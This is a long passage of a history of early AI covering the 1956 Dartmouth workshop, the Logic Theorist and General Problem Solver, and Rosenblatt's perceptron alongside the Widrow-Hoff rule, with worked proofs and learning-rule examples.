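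McCarthy wanted to design an artificial language in which a computer could make conjectures and refer to its own progress, as people do in English. People then used formal languages either to instruct computers or to express parts of mathematics, usually at much greater length than in an informal argument. He hoped the new language would help him program a machine to learn to play games well.

The proposal therefore did not commit the field to symbolic AI. McCarthy's plan and the section on language were closer to that approach, but Shannon, Minsky and Rochester were all working on models of the brain.

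### The grant

The four asked for $13,500, although the items in their budget add up to $13,000. More than half was for six academics' salaries, at $1,200 each. They expected IBM and Bell Labs to pay their own employees.

Morison offered $7,500 for five weeks. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, Warren Weaver, a mathematician and the foundation's director of natural sciences, gave the proposal only restrained support and left the decision to Morison. In a letter of 30 November 1955, Morison told McCarthy that his colleagues found "this new field of mathematical models for thought" difficult to grasp. He called the grant "a modest gamble". IBM, Bell Labs and RAND also paid for their own researchers to attend.

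### Why McCarthy chose the name

Decades later, McCarthy gave two reasons for the name. One was his disappointment with *Automata Studies*. Shannon had wanted a modest title for the collection and ruled out any phrase that suggested machine intelligence. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian, and few dealt with making machines behave intelligently. For the summer project he wanted a name that stated the goal openly, or, as he put it, to "nail the flag to the mast". He vaguely remembered seeing or hearing the phrase "artificial intelligence" before, but nobody has found an earlier use.

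McCarthy's other reason for choosing the name was to avoid association with cybernetics. In a review of the 1987 book *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that he thought cybernetics was misguided in concentrating on analog feedback. He also wanted to avoid having to either accept Norbert Wiener "as a guru" or argue with him. Holme and Tsvetkova report the view that the name was a political choice, meant to set the work apart from neighbouring fields.

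In 1956 artificial intelligence was separate from cybernetics and automata studies mostly in name. The proposal does not criticize cybernetics, and McCarthy did not keep cyberneticists away. The people who came to Dartmouth included Ashby, Warren McCulloch, Julian Bigelow, who had written an early paper on feedback with Wiener, and Oliver Selfridge, who had belonged to Wiener's circle at MIT. The overlap with automata studies was just as large, since McCarthy and Shannon were still editing the book and Minsky was contributing to it. Kline (2011), in *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, used unpublished archives to study the workshop's origins and described the relationships among the three fields as complex.

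Several other names were in use. Shannon preferred "automata studies", and many people spoke of "thinking machines". Allen Newell and Herbert Simon called their work "complex information processing". Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, said at a 2006 panel that this phrase was appealing because it covered both human and artificial intelligence (transcribed in Chao and Aggarwal, *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*, 2006). The organisers of a British symposium in 1958 chose "mechanisation of thought processes". Trenchard More, who attended the workshop as a student, said fifty years later that he had never liked either "artificial" or "intelligence".

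### Who came, and for how long

McCarthy lost his list of participants, so the best evidence comes from two men who took notes, More and Ray Solomonoff. Solomonoff was a physicist by training who worked for a small research company in New York. Minsky had recommended him partly because he filled notebooks with other people's ideas, including those he disagreed with. His widow, Grace Solomonoff, based her history mainly on his notes and says it gives a "Ray's eye view" of the summer.

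According to these notes, the workshop ran for about eight weeks, from around 18 June to 17 August, rather than the six historians have often reported. In May, McCarthy had told Morison to expect eleven people.

| Person | Planned stay | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Ray Solomonoff | Whole period | Stayed for the whole period |
| Julian Bigelow | Whole period | Came for part of it and led a discussion on 15 August |
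| Donald MacKay, John Holland | Whole period | Did not come |
| Claude Shannon, Oliver Selfridge | Four weeks | Came for part of the summer |
| Nathaniel Rochester | Four weeks | Came for part of the summer and sent More in his place for three weeks |
| Allen Newell, Herbert Simon | First two weeks | Came for a few days |

Ray Solomonoff's list of those who came has twenty entries, including one person identified only as a visitor's friend. Besides Ashby and McCulloch, it includes the mathematicians John Nash and Abraham Robinson and two IBM programmers, Arthur Samuel and Alex Bernstein. Citing Kline, Grace Solomonoff adds Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark, who had simulated a neural network at MIT two years earlier. Many stayed for a day or less. On a typical day, three to eight people met on the top floor of the mathematics department. For the week of 23 July, More's attendance record shows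 five people on Monday, seven on Tuesday and three on Friday.

Turing and von Neumann would likely have attended, but Turing had died in 1954 and von Neumann was ill with the cancer that killed him in early 1957.

### What they discussed

Most participants described projects they had brought with them. On 23 July Ashby explained his homeostat, an electrical machine with four connected units, each with a magnetic needle. If the machine was stable, the needles stayed near the centre. If a needle swung far enough to hit a stop, the machine changed some of its own connections, and it kept doing so until it became stable. The listeners noted that the machine kept no memory of earlier solutions, so if it adapted to situation A and then to B, it took just as long to adapt to A again. They also noted that the time it needed grew exponentially with the number of units. If each unit had ten settings,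 four units would have 10,000 combinations and eight would have 100 million.

McCarthy thought the only real problem was how to speed up this sort of search. He came up with one method after Bernstein described a chess program he was writing. Suppose a program has found a move that guarantees it a score of at least 3. It then looks at a second move and finds a reply by the opponent that would hold its score to 1. The program can reject the second move immediately, because the opponent's other replies can't make that move worth more than 1. This method, now called alpha-beta pruning, gives the same answer as a full search in less time. In *The Dartmouth Workshop* (2006), McCarthy recalled recommending it to Bernstein, who was unconvinced.

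Minsky proposed a program for proving theorems in geometry. It would draw a diagram and try to prove only statements that were true in the diagram, so that it avoided many false ones. Newell and Simon, whom McCarthy called "the stars of the show", presented the Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program they had written with Cliff Shaw. Samuel talked about a checkers program that learned from experience. McCarthy later wrote that only Newell and Simon's group and Samuel's had results from working programs.

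Ray Solomonoff, who was working on prediction, circulated *An Inductive Inference Machine* (Solomonoff, 1956) during the summer. It described a machine that would learn from worked examples by finding patterns in symbols. He asked McCarthy how anyone could predict what came next in a long sequence of symbols that described real events. The next day McCarthy told him to imagine finding a computer in an old house that had printed the sequence so far and was about to print the next symbol. McCarthy suggested that Solomonoff would bet on that symbol being right. Solomonoff later turned this idea into a mathematical theory of prediction, published in 1964. The theory covers every program that could have printed the sequence and gives shorter programs more weight. In the simplest version, a program of n binary digits has weight 2⁻ⁿ, so a program of 10 digits counts four times as much as one of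 12.

### What the workshop did not achieve

McCarthy had hoped the group would work together on one problem. On 7 August he suggested chess. According to Ray Solomonoff's notes, Selfridge and Rochester would go along with it if necessary, Shannon doubted it was very relevant, and Minsky was "very much against" it and wanted more interest in his geometry project. Rochester preferred problems from a probability textbook. The group never agreed on a project.

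The workshop did not publish a report either. McCarthy planned to present several papers at an Institute of Radio Engineers symposium in September but missed a deadline. The proceedings contained only two papers connected with the workshop, one by Newell and Simon on the Logic Theorist and one by Rochester and his colleagues on computer simulations of Hebb's cell assemblies.

McCarthy sometimes blamed the size of the grant. But in 1987 he doubted that the group had spent all of the $7,500, and said the trouble was that the money came through in December, when most people had already made plans for the summer. In 2006 he said the main reason was that the participants mostly kept to their own research agendas. This explanation fits the notes best, since even the people who were there in August could not agree on what to do.

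Ray Solomonoff privately judged that the project "wasn't very suggestive". He most valued getting his own report copied, and also listed as benefits meeting some interesting people and learning "how poor most thought in this field is". Trenchard More had a much higher opinion of the project and named about a dozen participants who had influenced him.

### Did the workshop found the field?

Dartmouth's *The Research Conference Where AI Began* calls the workshop "the birth of this field of research", a claim the college repeated for the seventieth anniversary in 2026. *Ethics through the Facets of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as the field's "birth certificate". The University of Sydney (2024) traces everything now known about machine learning, neural networks and deep learning back to that summer, but neural-network research is older. McCulloch and Pitts published their model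 in 1943, and the 1955 proposal lists half a dozen groups already working on the subject.

The historian Thomas Haigh, in *Conjoined Twins*, argues instead that AI began as a brand. Researchers at a few elite institutions used it to connect their work with an ambitious goal and to win support, and it covered several existing lines of research. McCarthy's recollections support much of this. He recalled that Newell and Simon had started about two years before the workshop, and that Samuel and Bernstein had also begun writing programs. He added that those already working on AI mostly continued as before, while those who mainly worked on other problems did not take it up.

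The workshop helped some ideas spread. Rochester took Minsky's geometry project back to IBM and gave it to a new employee, Herbert Gelernter, who had a working theorem prover by 1959. McCarthy learned from Newell and Simon how to represent formulas as lists of symbols in a computer's memory. He disliked their programming language, and his attempts to find a better one led to Lisp in 1958, which became the standard language of AI research.

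The workshop may also have changed Minsky's mind about neural networks, of which he later became the best-known critic. In a tribute written after Ray Solomonoff's death, Minsky said that his friend's early ideas about symbolic prediction had "completely replaced" his own work on learning in networks. But he was writing for a memorial, more than fifty years after the workshop. The field as a whole changed more slowly. Haigh cites an analysis of citations in which connectionist work was more prominent than symbolic work into the early 1960s.

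After the summer, McCarthy sent 47 interested people a list of one another's names. In it, he and his colleagues defined the field's problem as getting a machine to do things that people would call intelligent if a human did them. This was narrower than some earlier ideas. In 1949 Edmund Berkeley, who wrote the first popular book on computers, had counted any machine that handled information automatically as a thinking machine. Haigh points out that AI researchers reserved "thinking" for tasks that were hard to program, such as learning or proving theorems.

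McCarthy believed that the Dartmouth workshop was also the first to publicly emphasize programming computers rather than building special machines. Turing had published the idea first, in 1950. But when McCarthy asked a panel of early researchers in about 1979 whether they had read Turing's paper early in their work, they said no.

There is therefore a fairly good case for calling the workshop a founding in the sense that a group of researchers acquired a common name and goal there, but the case that the research began there is weak. McCarthy took a similar view in 2006, when he said that, contrary to his expectations, the workshop's symbolic role had mattered more than its results.

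### Laboratories and funding after 1956

The name soon proved useful. In the spring of 1958 McCarthy and Minsky told Jerome Wiesner, who ran MIT's electronics laboratory, that they wanted to start an artificial intelligence laboratory. McCarthy recalled that Wiesner was enthusiastic, where he might otherwise have given them "a blank stare". Their group grew into the MIT AI Lab. By 1962 McCarthy had moved to Stanford, where his project became the Stanford AI Lab in 1966. Newell and Simon had their own group at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, which set up a computer science department in 1965. These were the three leading American centres for AI. Dartmouth did not become a major centre, but the four men who founded these three had all attended its workshop. All four were also among the first eleven winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

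The companies played a smaller part afterwards. IBM had tolerated AI research without much interest, but according to McCarthy it became hostile in 1959 and stayed so until about 1983. The Rockefeller Foundation's spending on computer science peaked with the workshop, because military and corporate money was becoming far more plentiful.

Most of the new money for AI came from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) of the US Defense Department. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had argued in about 1960 that the air force was building large command systems without paying for the basic science behind them. ARPA offered him an office and a budget to fund that science, and he spent some of the money on AI. McCarthy thought that AI would have grown much more slowly if it had needed approval from committees of physicists, biologists and engineers.

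Some historians think this growth came at the expense of cybernetics. Cariani, quoted in *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Adaptively Selected Data* (2025), wrote in 2010 that by the mid-1960s supporters of symbolic AI controlled national funding and "ruthlessly defunded" cybernetics. At the 2006 panel, Feigenbaum rejected the idea of a deliberate break, and McCarthy's account suggests that ARPA's money was new, not taken from anyone. However, both men benefited from that money, and new funding can still favour one approach over another.

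Newell and Simon had begun their research before the workshop. Afterward they returned to Pittsburgh, and for some years they continued to call their research "complex information processing" rather than "artificial intelligence."

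## The Logic Theorist and symbolic AI at Carnegie Tech, 1955 to 1975

The Logic Theorist was a program that searched for proofs of theorems in logic, and some historians regard it as the first AI program. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon designed it in 1955 and 1956 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that worked mainly for the US Air Force, and at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. Over the next twenty years, Newell and Simon developed its methods into a general theory that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols.

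### From air defence to logic

Newell and Shaw first worked together on a full-scale mock-up of an air-defence station at RAND, where researchers studied how crews decided whether to send up planes. The two men used an IBM calculator to print imitation radar maps. In *In Pursuit of Mind*, Laird and Rosenbloom (1992) write that Newell and Shaw learned from this work that computers could process symbols as well as numbers. Simon, who became a consultant to the laboratory in 1952, learned the same from their program. In November 1954 Newell heard Oliver Selfridge describe a program that recognised patterns, and decided to do this kind of work full-time. He began with chess, but the computers of the time had too little memory for his design.

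Simon persuaded Newell to move to Carnegie in the spring of 1955, although Newell still worked for RAND. Shaw stayed in California with the computer, and the three collaborated by telephone, teletype and travel. They considered writing a geometry program, but it would have had to deal with diagrams. They switched to logic, partly because Simon owned a copy of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic.

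### How the program searched for a proof

The theorems came from chapter 2 of *Principia*. They contain only variables such as p and q, which stand for statements, and a few connecting symbols: ~p means "not p", p ∨ q means "p or q, or both", and p → q means "p implies q". *Principia* defines p → q as ~p ∨ q.

The program started from the theorem it had to prove and worked backwards towards axioms and theorems it already had.

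| Method | To prove | Find a known theorem of the form | Then prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | B | B, after replacing its variables | Nothing more |
| Detachment | B | A → B | A |
| Forward chaining | A → C | A → B | B → C |
| Backward chaining | A → C | B → C | A → B |

Detachment and chaining replace the original problem with a new one. The program tried to solve each new problem by substitution, and if that failed, it could apply detachment or chaining again. These methods are *heuristics*, rules of thumb that often shorten a search but do not guarantee success.

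Theorem *2.55 is a short example:

~p → ((p ∨ q) → q)

In words, if p is false, and at least one of p and q is true, then q is true. The 1956 version of the program proves it as follows:

1. By the definition of "implies", the theorem is the same as ~~p ∨ (~(p ∨ q) ∨ q).
2. Axiom *1.5 is (A ∨ (B ∨ C)) → (B ∨ (A ∨ C)). If A is ~(p ∨ q), B is ~~p and C is q, the right-hand side of the axiom is the theorem.
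3. By detachment, it is now enough to prove the left-hand side, ~(p ∨ q) ∨ (~~p ∨ q).
4. By the definition of "implies", this is (p ∨ q) → (~p → q), which is the earlier theorem *2.53. Substitution completes the proof.

### Hand simulation and the first machine proof

The Logic Theorist was not yet running on a computer when Newell and Simon attended the Dartmouth workshop in the summer of 1956. Newell and Simon's RAND report *The Logic Theory Machine* (1956) presents a specification of the program, not a computer implementation. Moews and Shrager (2026), in the expanded study *Executable Archaeology*, show that the 1956 program was in a notation that no computer could yet execute, correcting the common story that Newell and Simon brought a running program to the workshop. Shrager (2026) had repeated that story in March in an earlier paper with the same main title, writing that they brought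 "a system that actually ran", although the paper later explains that no machine was running the program at the time.

Simon simulated the program by hand on 15 December 1955, and in January he told a class that he and Newell had "invented a thinking machine" over Christmas. Edward Feigenbaum, who was in the room, recalled that the students looked blank. In later simulations, Simon's wife, his children and some graduate students carried out parts of the program.

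The Logic Theorist produced its first machine proof on 9 August 1956, during the Dartmouth workshop, when it proved theorem *2.01 of Principia Mathematica, (p → ~p) → ~p, on RAND's JOHNNIAC computer. In 1957 Newell, Shaw and Simon reported that the program had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of the book.

### List processing

To run the program on the JOHNNIAC, Newell, Shaw and Simon had to create a programming language, which they called the Information Processing Language (IPL). A search for proofs constantly creates new formulas, and nobody can predict how many there will be or how long they will get. IPL therefore stored a formula as a *linked list*. Each cell of memory gives the location of one item and of the next cell, so the cells can be anywhere in memory. The formula p ∨ q might look like this:

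| Cell | Item | Next cell |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | p | 205 |
| 205 | ∨ | 131 |
| 131 | q | End of list |

To change the formula to p ∨ ~q, the program puts ~ into any free cell, say 300, and links that cell to 131. It then changes the link in cell 205 from 131 to 300 and leaves everything else in place.

IPL was hard to read, and programmers had to free unused memory cells manually. McCarthy's Lisp, which drew on IPL and later replaced it, reclaimed them automatically. IPL also influenced the list-processing software behind the chatbot ELIZA.

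### The 2026 reconstruction

Moews and Shrager ran the 1956 and 1963 versions of the Logic Theorist on the same 52 theorems. Stefferud (1963) had rewritten the program in a later form of IPL as a teaching aid, in a report also called *The Logic Theory Machine*.

| Version | Theorems proved, out of 52 | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 40 | 2026 rerun |
| 1957 | 38 | Published in 1957 |
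| 1963 | 33, plus 2 doubtful proofs | 2026 rerun |

The 1956 listing needed repairs before it would work. One routine could loop forever when it tried to replace a variable with a formula containing that variable, because each replacement created another instance to replace. The program could also detect that it had found a proof but could not print it, so Moews added a way to print proofs.

The difference between 40 and 38 does not show that the 1956 version was better, because Newell, Shaw and Simon seem not to have published the time and memory limits they used in 1957, and the 1957 version proved at least one theorem, *2.17, that the 1956 version missed in the rerun. The rerun is more useful as a check on a prediction from May 1956, when Newell and Simon wrote that, judging by their hand simulations, the program would prove the theorems in the chapter. With a limit of 50 substitution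 attempts per theorem, it failed on 12 of the first 52.

The 1963 version made mistakes in logic. From "q or r" and "r implies s" it correctly concluded "q or s", but it applied the same pattern to every connecting symbol, including "if and only if". Suppose q and r are false and s is true. Then "q if and only if r" and "r implies s" are both true, but "q if and only if s" is false. The faulty rule let the program prove *2.13, p ∨ ~~~p, which Newell, Shaw and Simon had said the Logic Theorist could not prove. The conclusion is still correct because the theorem uses "or", for which the rule is valid.

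Its proof of *2.2, p → (p ∨ q), is doubtful for a different reason. One step is valid only if an extra variable, c, later turns out to stand for q.

As in the 1957 experiment, the program could use all the earlier theorems, including any it had failed to prove, so a successful proof did not mean that it had derived everything from the axioms. For example, the 1963 version proved *2.55 from *2.25 and *2.53, though it had failed to prove either one in the rerun.

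### The program as an author

The Logic Theorist also found a proof of *2.85 that was shorter than Whitehead and Russell's. Simon sent Russell the report on the program with a letter dated 2 October 1956, according to the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 3085* (2014). When Simon showed him the new proof, Russell "responded with delight".

A Carnegie working paper on the improved proof, dated 13 January 1958, lists its authors as L. T. (the Logic Theorist), A. Newell, J. C. Shaw and H. A. Simon. According to *The Logic Theorist and its children*, a Swarthmore College web page, the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* was apparently unwilling to publish a paper with a machine as co-author.

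The question of AI authorship came up again in 2026, when OpenAI listed only itself as the author of its paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, according to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026). The Leiden Declaration, a public statement about AI and mathematics, reserves authorship for humans. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* describes several mathematicians who did not sign it because they thought an AI system that produces a valid proof can sometimes deserve the credit.

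### Hao Wang's criticism

The logician Hao Wang thought that the Logic Theorist was a poor way to prove theorems. In the summer of 1958 he wrote a program at IBM that proved the same 52 theorems in less than five minutes. Wang (1960), in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics*, compared its times with the published ones:

| Theorem | Logic Theorist | Wang's program |
|---|---|---|
| *2.45 | Proved in 12 minutes | Proved in about 3 seconds |
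| *2.31 | Gave up after 23 minutes | Proved in about 6 seconds |

Wang's program did not search through known theorems. It put the assumptions on the left and the possible conclusions on the right, then removed the connecting symbols one at a time. A line is valid if at least one formula on the right must be true whenever all those on the left are true. Theorem *2.45, ~(p ∨ q) → ~p, takes three steps:

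| Left | Right | Step |
|---|---|---|
| ~(p ∨ q) | ~p | Start |
| (empty) | ~p, p ∨ q | Move the formula on the left across and remove its "not" |
| p | p ∨ q | Move ~p across and remove its "not" |
| p | p, q | Split the "or" |

The same variable, p, is now on both sides, so the theorem is true. Each step removes a symbol, so the procedure always ends with a proof or a counterexample.

Newell, Shaw and Simon had defended heuristics by describing an exhaustive procedure that would need thousands of years to prove *2.45. Wang replied that they had chosen a particularly inefficient procedure. The two programs ran on different computers, but Wang's method accounts for most of the difference in speed. His criticism is convincing if the goal is to prove theorems in this part of logic.

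In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), Newell, Shaw and Simon instead wanted a theory that would predict how well people solve problems and explain the processes they use. Wang's program didn't help with this, since few people look for a proof by mechanically removing symbols. But to show that the Logic Theorist was a better model of human thought, they needed to compare it with people.

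### The General Problem Solver

Newell and Simon asked people to think aloud while they worked on logic problems, then analysed the transcripts. The people were more goal-directed than the Logic Theorist. They compared their current formula with the one they wanted, then chose a step that would reduce the difference. Newell and Simon called this *means-ends analysis*, and in 1957 they and Shaw began to build it into a new program, the General Problem Solver (GPS).

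GPS described every problem in terms of *states*, which are possible situations, and *operators*, which are actions that change one state into another. It then repeated the following steps:

1. Compare the current state with the goal and find the most important difference.
2. Choose the operator that best reduces it.
3. If the operator can be used now, use it.
4. If not, treat whatever prevents its use as a new problem, and solve that in the same way first.

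Laird and Rosenbloom illustrate this with a journey from Carnegie Mellon to an office in California. The main difference is a distance of more than 2,000 miles, and the best operator for reducing it is a flight. The traveller can't board a plane because she is not at the airport and has no ticket. GPS would first solve the problems of getting to the airport and buying a ticket, then return to the flight.

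The program was general because its problem-solving method was separate from its description of any particular task. Newell and his colleagues used it on a variety of problems. But a programmer had to supply each description, including which operators and facts mattered (the traveller's money, for instance, but not the colour of her coat). Working out that description is often the hardest part of solving a problem.

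GPS was also less flexible than the people it imitated, who would sketch a whole plan, ignoring the details, and then go back to fill them in. Newell and Simon added a planning stage to later versions, but these still could not switch between the plan and the details as freely as people did.

Puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit, revealed another difficulty. Given that D is 5, the last column is 5 + 5 = 10, so T is 0 and 1 carries over. The next column is L + L + 1, so R must be odd. A person sees this by applying a specific piece of knowledge rather than by measuring the distance to the solution. Newell and Simon therefore began to write knowledge as separate if-then rules, called *productions*, each of which applies whenever its condition is met. One such rule might be "if a column adds a letter to itself and receives a carry of 1,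 its result is odd".

Newell lectured on these rules in 1967 at Stanford, where Feigenbaum by then worked. Feigenbaum and his colleague Bruce Buchanan adopted them for DENDRAL, a program for working out the structure of molecules. DENDRAL was the forerunner of *expert systems*, which store specialists' knowledge as rules.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon received the Turing Award in 1975 and used their lecture to state the theory behind this work. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1976) defined a *physical symbol system* as a machine that contains symbols and processes for creating, changing, copying and destroying structures made from them. The symbols are physical patterns, such as electrical states in a computer's memory. When a structure refers to an object, the system can use the structure to affect the object or to behave in a way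 that depends on it. A structure can also refer to a process, which the system can then carry out. A computer running Lisp fits the definition closely.

Their hypothesis was that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". *Sufficient* meant that people could organise any large enough symbol system to show general intelligence. *Necessary* meant that anything with general intelligence, including a human being, would prove on analysis to be a symbol system. They compared the hypothesis to the theory that all living things consist of cells, another short, general statement that guides what scientists look for and leaves the details to later research.

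Newell and Simon presented the physical symbol system hypothesis as an empirical claim that could be false. The Logic Theorist and GPS gave some support to the idea that symbol manipulation is sufficient for general intelligence, because they solved several kinds of problem that people find difficult, but they were still far from general intelligence. The idea that it is necessary was harder to support, because a program that solves a problem with symbols does not show that nothing else could. It is also hard to test, because a neural network may have no symbols for the concepts it has learned, but a computer that simulates the network is itself a symbol system. The hypothesis therefore conflicts with connectionism only if it means that the symbols must represent the things the system is thinking about.

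### Defence funding and the three laboratories

Military money supported this research from the beginning. RAND employed Newell and Shaw and owned the computer that ran the Logic Theorist two years before the Defense Department set up ARPA. In their 1976 paper, Newell and Simon thank the National Institutes of Mental Health as well as ARPA, whose support was monitored by the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. The mental health funding suggests that their work also appealed to funders interested in psychology.

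ARPA also supported the AI laboratories at MIT and Stanford. It concentrated its money on a few laboratories and renewed their funding for years, so they could buy large computers and train students without having to produce anything a company would pay for. Ideas moved between the three laboratories, as Lisp and DENDRAL had shown. By 1975 symbolic AI was the dominant approach in the field. In 1982 Geoffrey Hinton, who worked on neural networks, joined Newell and Simon's department.

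## The perceptron and the case against it, 1957 to 1969

The perceptron was a neural network that learned to sort images into categories. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed it at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, with money from the US Navy. In the early 1960s it was the best-known rival to symbolic AI. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such machines could not do. American research on neural networks had already shrunk by then, and people still disagree about how much Minsky and Papert contributed to the decline.

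### Rosenblatt's machine

Rosenblatt had a doctorate in psychology from Cornell. He had worked on the perceptron project for over a year when the Office of Naval Research (ONR) began to support it in July 1957. In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) objected that McCulloch, Pitts and others had built models that worked only if every connection was in the right place. Brains differ from one another, and much of their wiring looked random, so he started with random connections and used probability theory instead of logic to predict what the network would do. He took much of his theory of learning from Hebb.

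A simple perceptron has three kinds of unit:

- **Sensory units** form an artificial retina. Each is 1 if light falls on it and 0 if not.
- **Association units** each receive fixed connections from a few sensory units, chosen at random. Some connections count as +1 and others as −1, and the unit fires if the total reaches its threshold.
- **Response units** give the answer. Each is a McCulloch-Pitts neuron with adjustable weights on the signals from the association units.

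The association units are hidden units, since nobody specifies what they should detect. Rosenblatt avoided the problem of training them by leaving their incoming connections fixed. Researchers therefore call the perceptron a single-layer network, although it has two layers of connections.

Rosenblatt's group finished a physical version, the Mark I, in the late 1950s. It filled a room and had 400 sensory units, 512 association units and 8 response units. Each weight was a variable resistor, like the volume knob on a radio, and a small electric motor turned it up or down.

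### The learning rule

The rule in the 1958 paper was not the one that textbooks now call the perceptron rule. In its simplest version, an association unit became stronger whenever it was active, much as in Hebb's theory. In 1960 Rosenblatt published a rule that changes the weights only after a mistake:

Δwᵢ = η (t − o) xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the signal from association unit i, wᵢ is its weight, t is the target output (0 or 1), o is the actual output, and η sets the size of the change. The weights of all active connections go up if the unit should have fired and did not, and down if it fired when it should not have. The threshold can be learned the same way if it is treated as an extra weight, b, on an input that is always 1. The unit then fires if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b is at least 0.

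Suppose a unit with two inputs has to learn OR. All its weights start at 0, η is 1, and the trainer presents the inputs (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) in turn, over and over. The unit makes five mistakes:

| Round | Inputs | Target | Sum | Output | New w₁ | New w₂ | New b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
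| 2 | 0, 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

After that it gets all four right, so the weights stop changing. Nobody had to work out the final weights in advance, as McCulloch and Pitts did.

### The convergence theorem

Rosenblatt also proved that if some set of weights classifies every example correctly, and the trainer keeps returning to every example, the rule will find such weights after a finite number of mistakes. Minsky later said that he had not believed this at first, and that he had "a tremendous admiration for Rosenblatt for guessing this theorem".

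Novikoff, in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*, a report for ONR, gave a proof that leads to a limit on the number of mistakes. Write each example as a list of its inputs, including the constant 1, and reverse all the signs if its target is 0. A set of weights is then correct if it gives every example a positive sum. Let R be the length of the longest example. Suppose that some weights u, of length 1, give every example a sum of at least γ (gamma). This number is the *margin*, the distance by which u gets the hardest example right. The number of mistakes, k, is then at most

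(R/γ)²

The proof compares two quantities as the weights w grow from zero, with η = 1:

1. Each mistake adds the misclassified example to w. This moves w by at least γ in the direction of u, so after k mistakes it has moved at least kγ in that direction.
2. The example had a zero or negative sum with the old weights, or it would not have been a mistake. Adding it therefore increases the squared length of w by at most R², and after k mistakes w is no longer than R√k.
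3. Since w can't extend further in one direction than its total length, kγ ≤ R√k, which gives k ≤ (R/γ)².

For OR, R² is 3 and the largest possible margin is 1/3, so the limit is 27 mistakes. The run above needed only five.

The theorem does not show whether a solution exists, or whether the machine will correctly classify images it has never seen. If there is no solution, the rule keeps changing the weights forever.

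### The 1958 demonstration

Rosenblatt and ONR presented the perceptron to the press in Washington in July 1958. The Mark I did not exist yet, so Rosenblatt simulated a perceptron on a five-ton IBM 704 computer. According to the Golden Goose Award, an American prize for publicly funded research, the computer received cards marked on the left or the right and learned to tell them apart after 50 trials. *The New York Times* described a test in which the program placed 97 of 100 squares on the correct side. It quoted Rosenblatt as saying that 30 to 40 squares were enough for the program to learn the difference.

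This was an easy task for a perceptron, which treats two images as similar if they cover many of the same points on the retina. Two squares on the left usually overlap, while a square on the left and one on the right do not. Olazaran (1991) points out in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* that the same machine could not have told squares from triangles of about the same size if they appeared on either side at random. A square on the left has far more points in common with a triangle on the left than with a square on the right.

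The newspaper reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, reproduce and "be conscious of its existence". Its successors were expected to recognise people and call out their names and, after one more difficult step, to translate speech instantly. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* quotes another headline from that week, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself".

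Rosenblatt complained in 1962 that the popular press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". But he had made some of the claims himself. In a summer article for the laboratory's magazine (Rosenblatt, 1958), he announced a machine that would identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". He suggested that perceptrons might one day write abstracts of scientific papers, land aircraft and describe what they saw in outer space. He also warned that nobody should expect practical applications soon, but the newspaper reports quoted by Olazaran left out that warning. Marshall Yovits, who managed the funding at ONR, told Olazaran that his office welcomed the publicity because a government agency needs public support.

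### The Widrow-Hoff rule

Bernard Widrow and his doctoral student Marcian Hoff published a different learning rule in 1960, a few months after Rosenblatt's. They worked in electrical engineering at Stanford, and Widrow says that the two groups made their discoveries independently. Their artificial neuron, the Adaline, also adds up weighted inputs and applies a threshold. But the rule looks at the sum, s, before the threshold turns it into a yes or a no. The targets are +1 and −1, and the error on one example is

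E = ½ (t − s)²

The slope of this error with respect to weight wᵢ is −(t − s) xᵢ. To reduce the error, the rule moves each weight a little in the opposite direction:

Δwᵢ = η (t − s) xᵢ

Gradient descent would not work on the perceptron's final output, because a small change in a weight usually leaves a yes-or-no answer unchanged, so there is no slope to follow.

For example, suppose both inputs are 1, both weights are 0.2, the target is +1, η is 0.1 and the threshold is left out. The sum is 0.4. A perceptron with its threshold at 0 already outputs +1, so its weights don't change. The Widrow-Hoff rule, in its usual form, gives an error of 0.6 and raises each weight by 0.06. The sum rises to 0.52, and (t − s)² falls from 0.36 to about 0.23.

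The difference matters most when no weights can classify every example correctly. In that case the perceptron rule never stops changing the weights, but with small steps the Widrow-Hoff rule approaches the weights with the smallest average squared error. However, the Widrow-Hoff rule may misclassify some examples that the perceptron rule would eventually get right. If an example has a target of +1 and a sum of 3, the Widrow-Hoff rule lowers the sum even though the answer was correct.

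Widrow thought Rosenblatt's random wiring was a mistake because it broke up any structure in the image. He once took an Adaline the size of a small suitcase to Cornell and gave it a simple problem in front of Rosenblatt and his students. By Widrow's account, they had great trouble getting their roomful of equipment to do the same.

The Widrow-Hoff rule proved more useful outside AI. Engineers used it in antennas that learn to suppress interference, and in modems and long-distance telephone lines to cancel echoes. It also became the starting point for backpropagation in the 1980s.

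### Why one layer cannot compute exclusive-or

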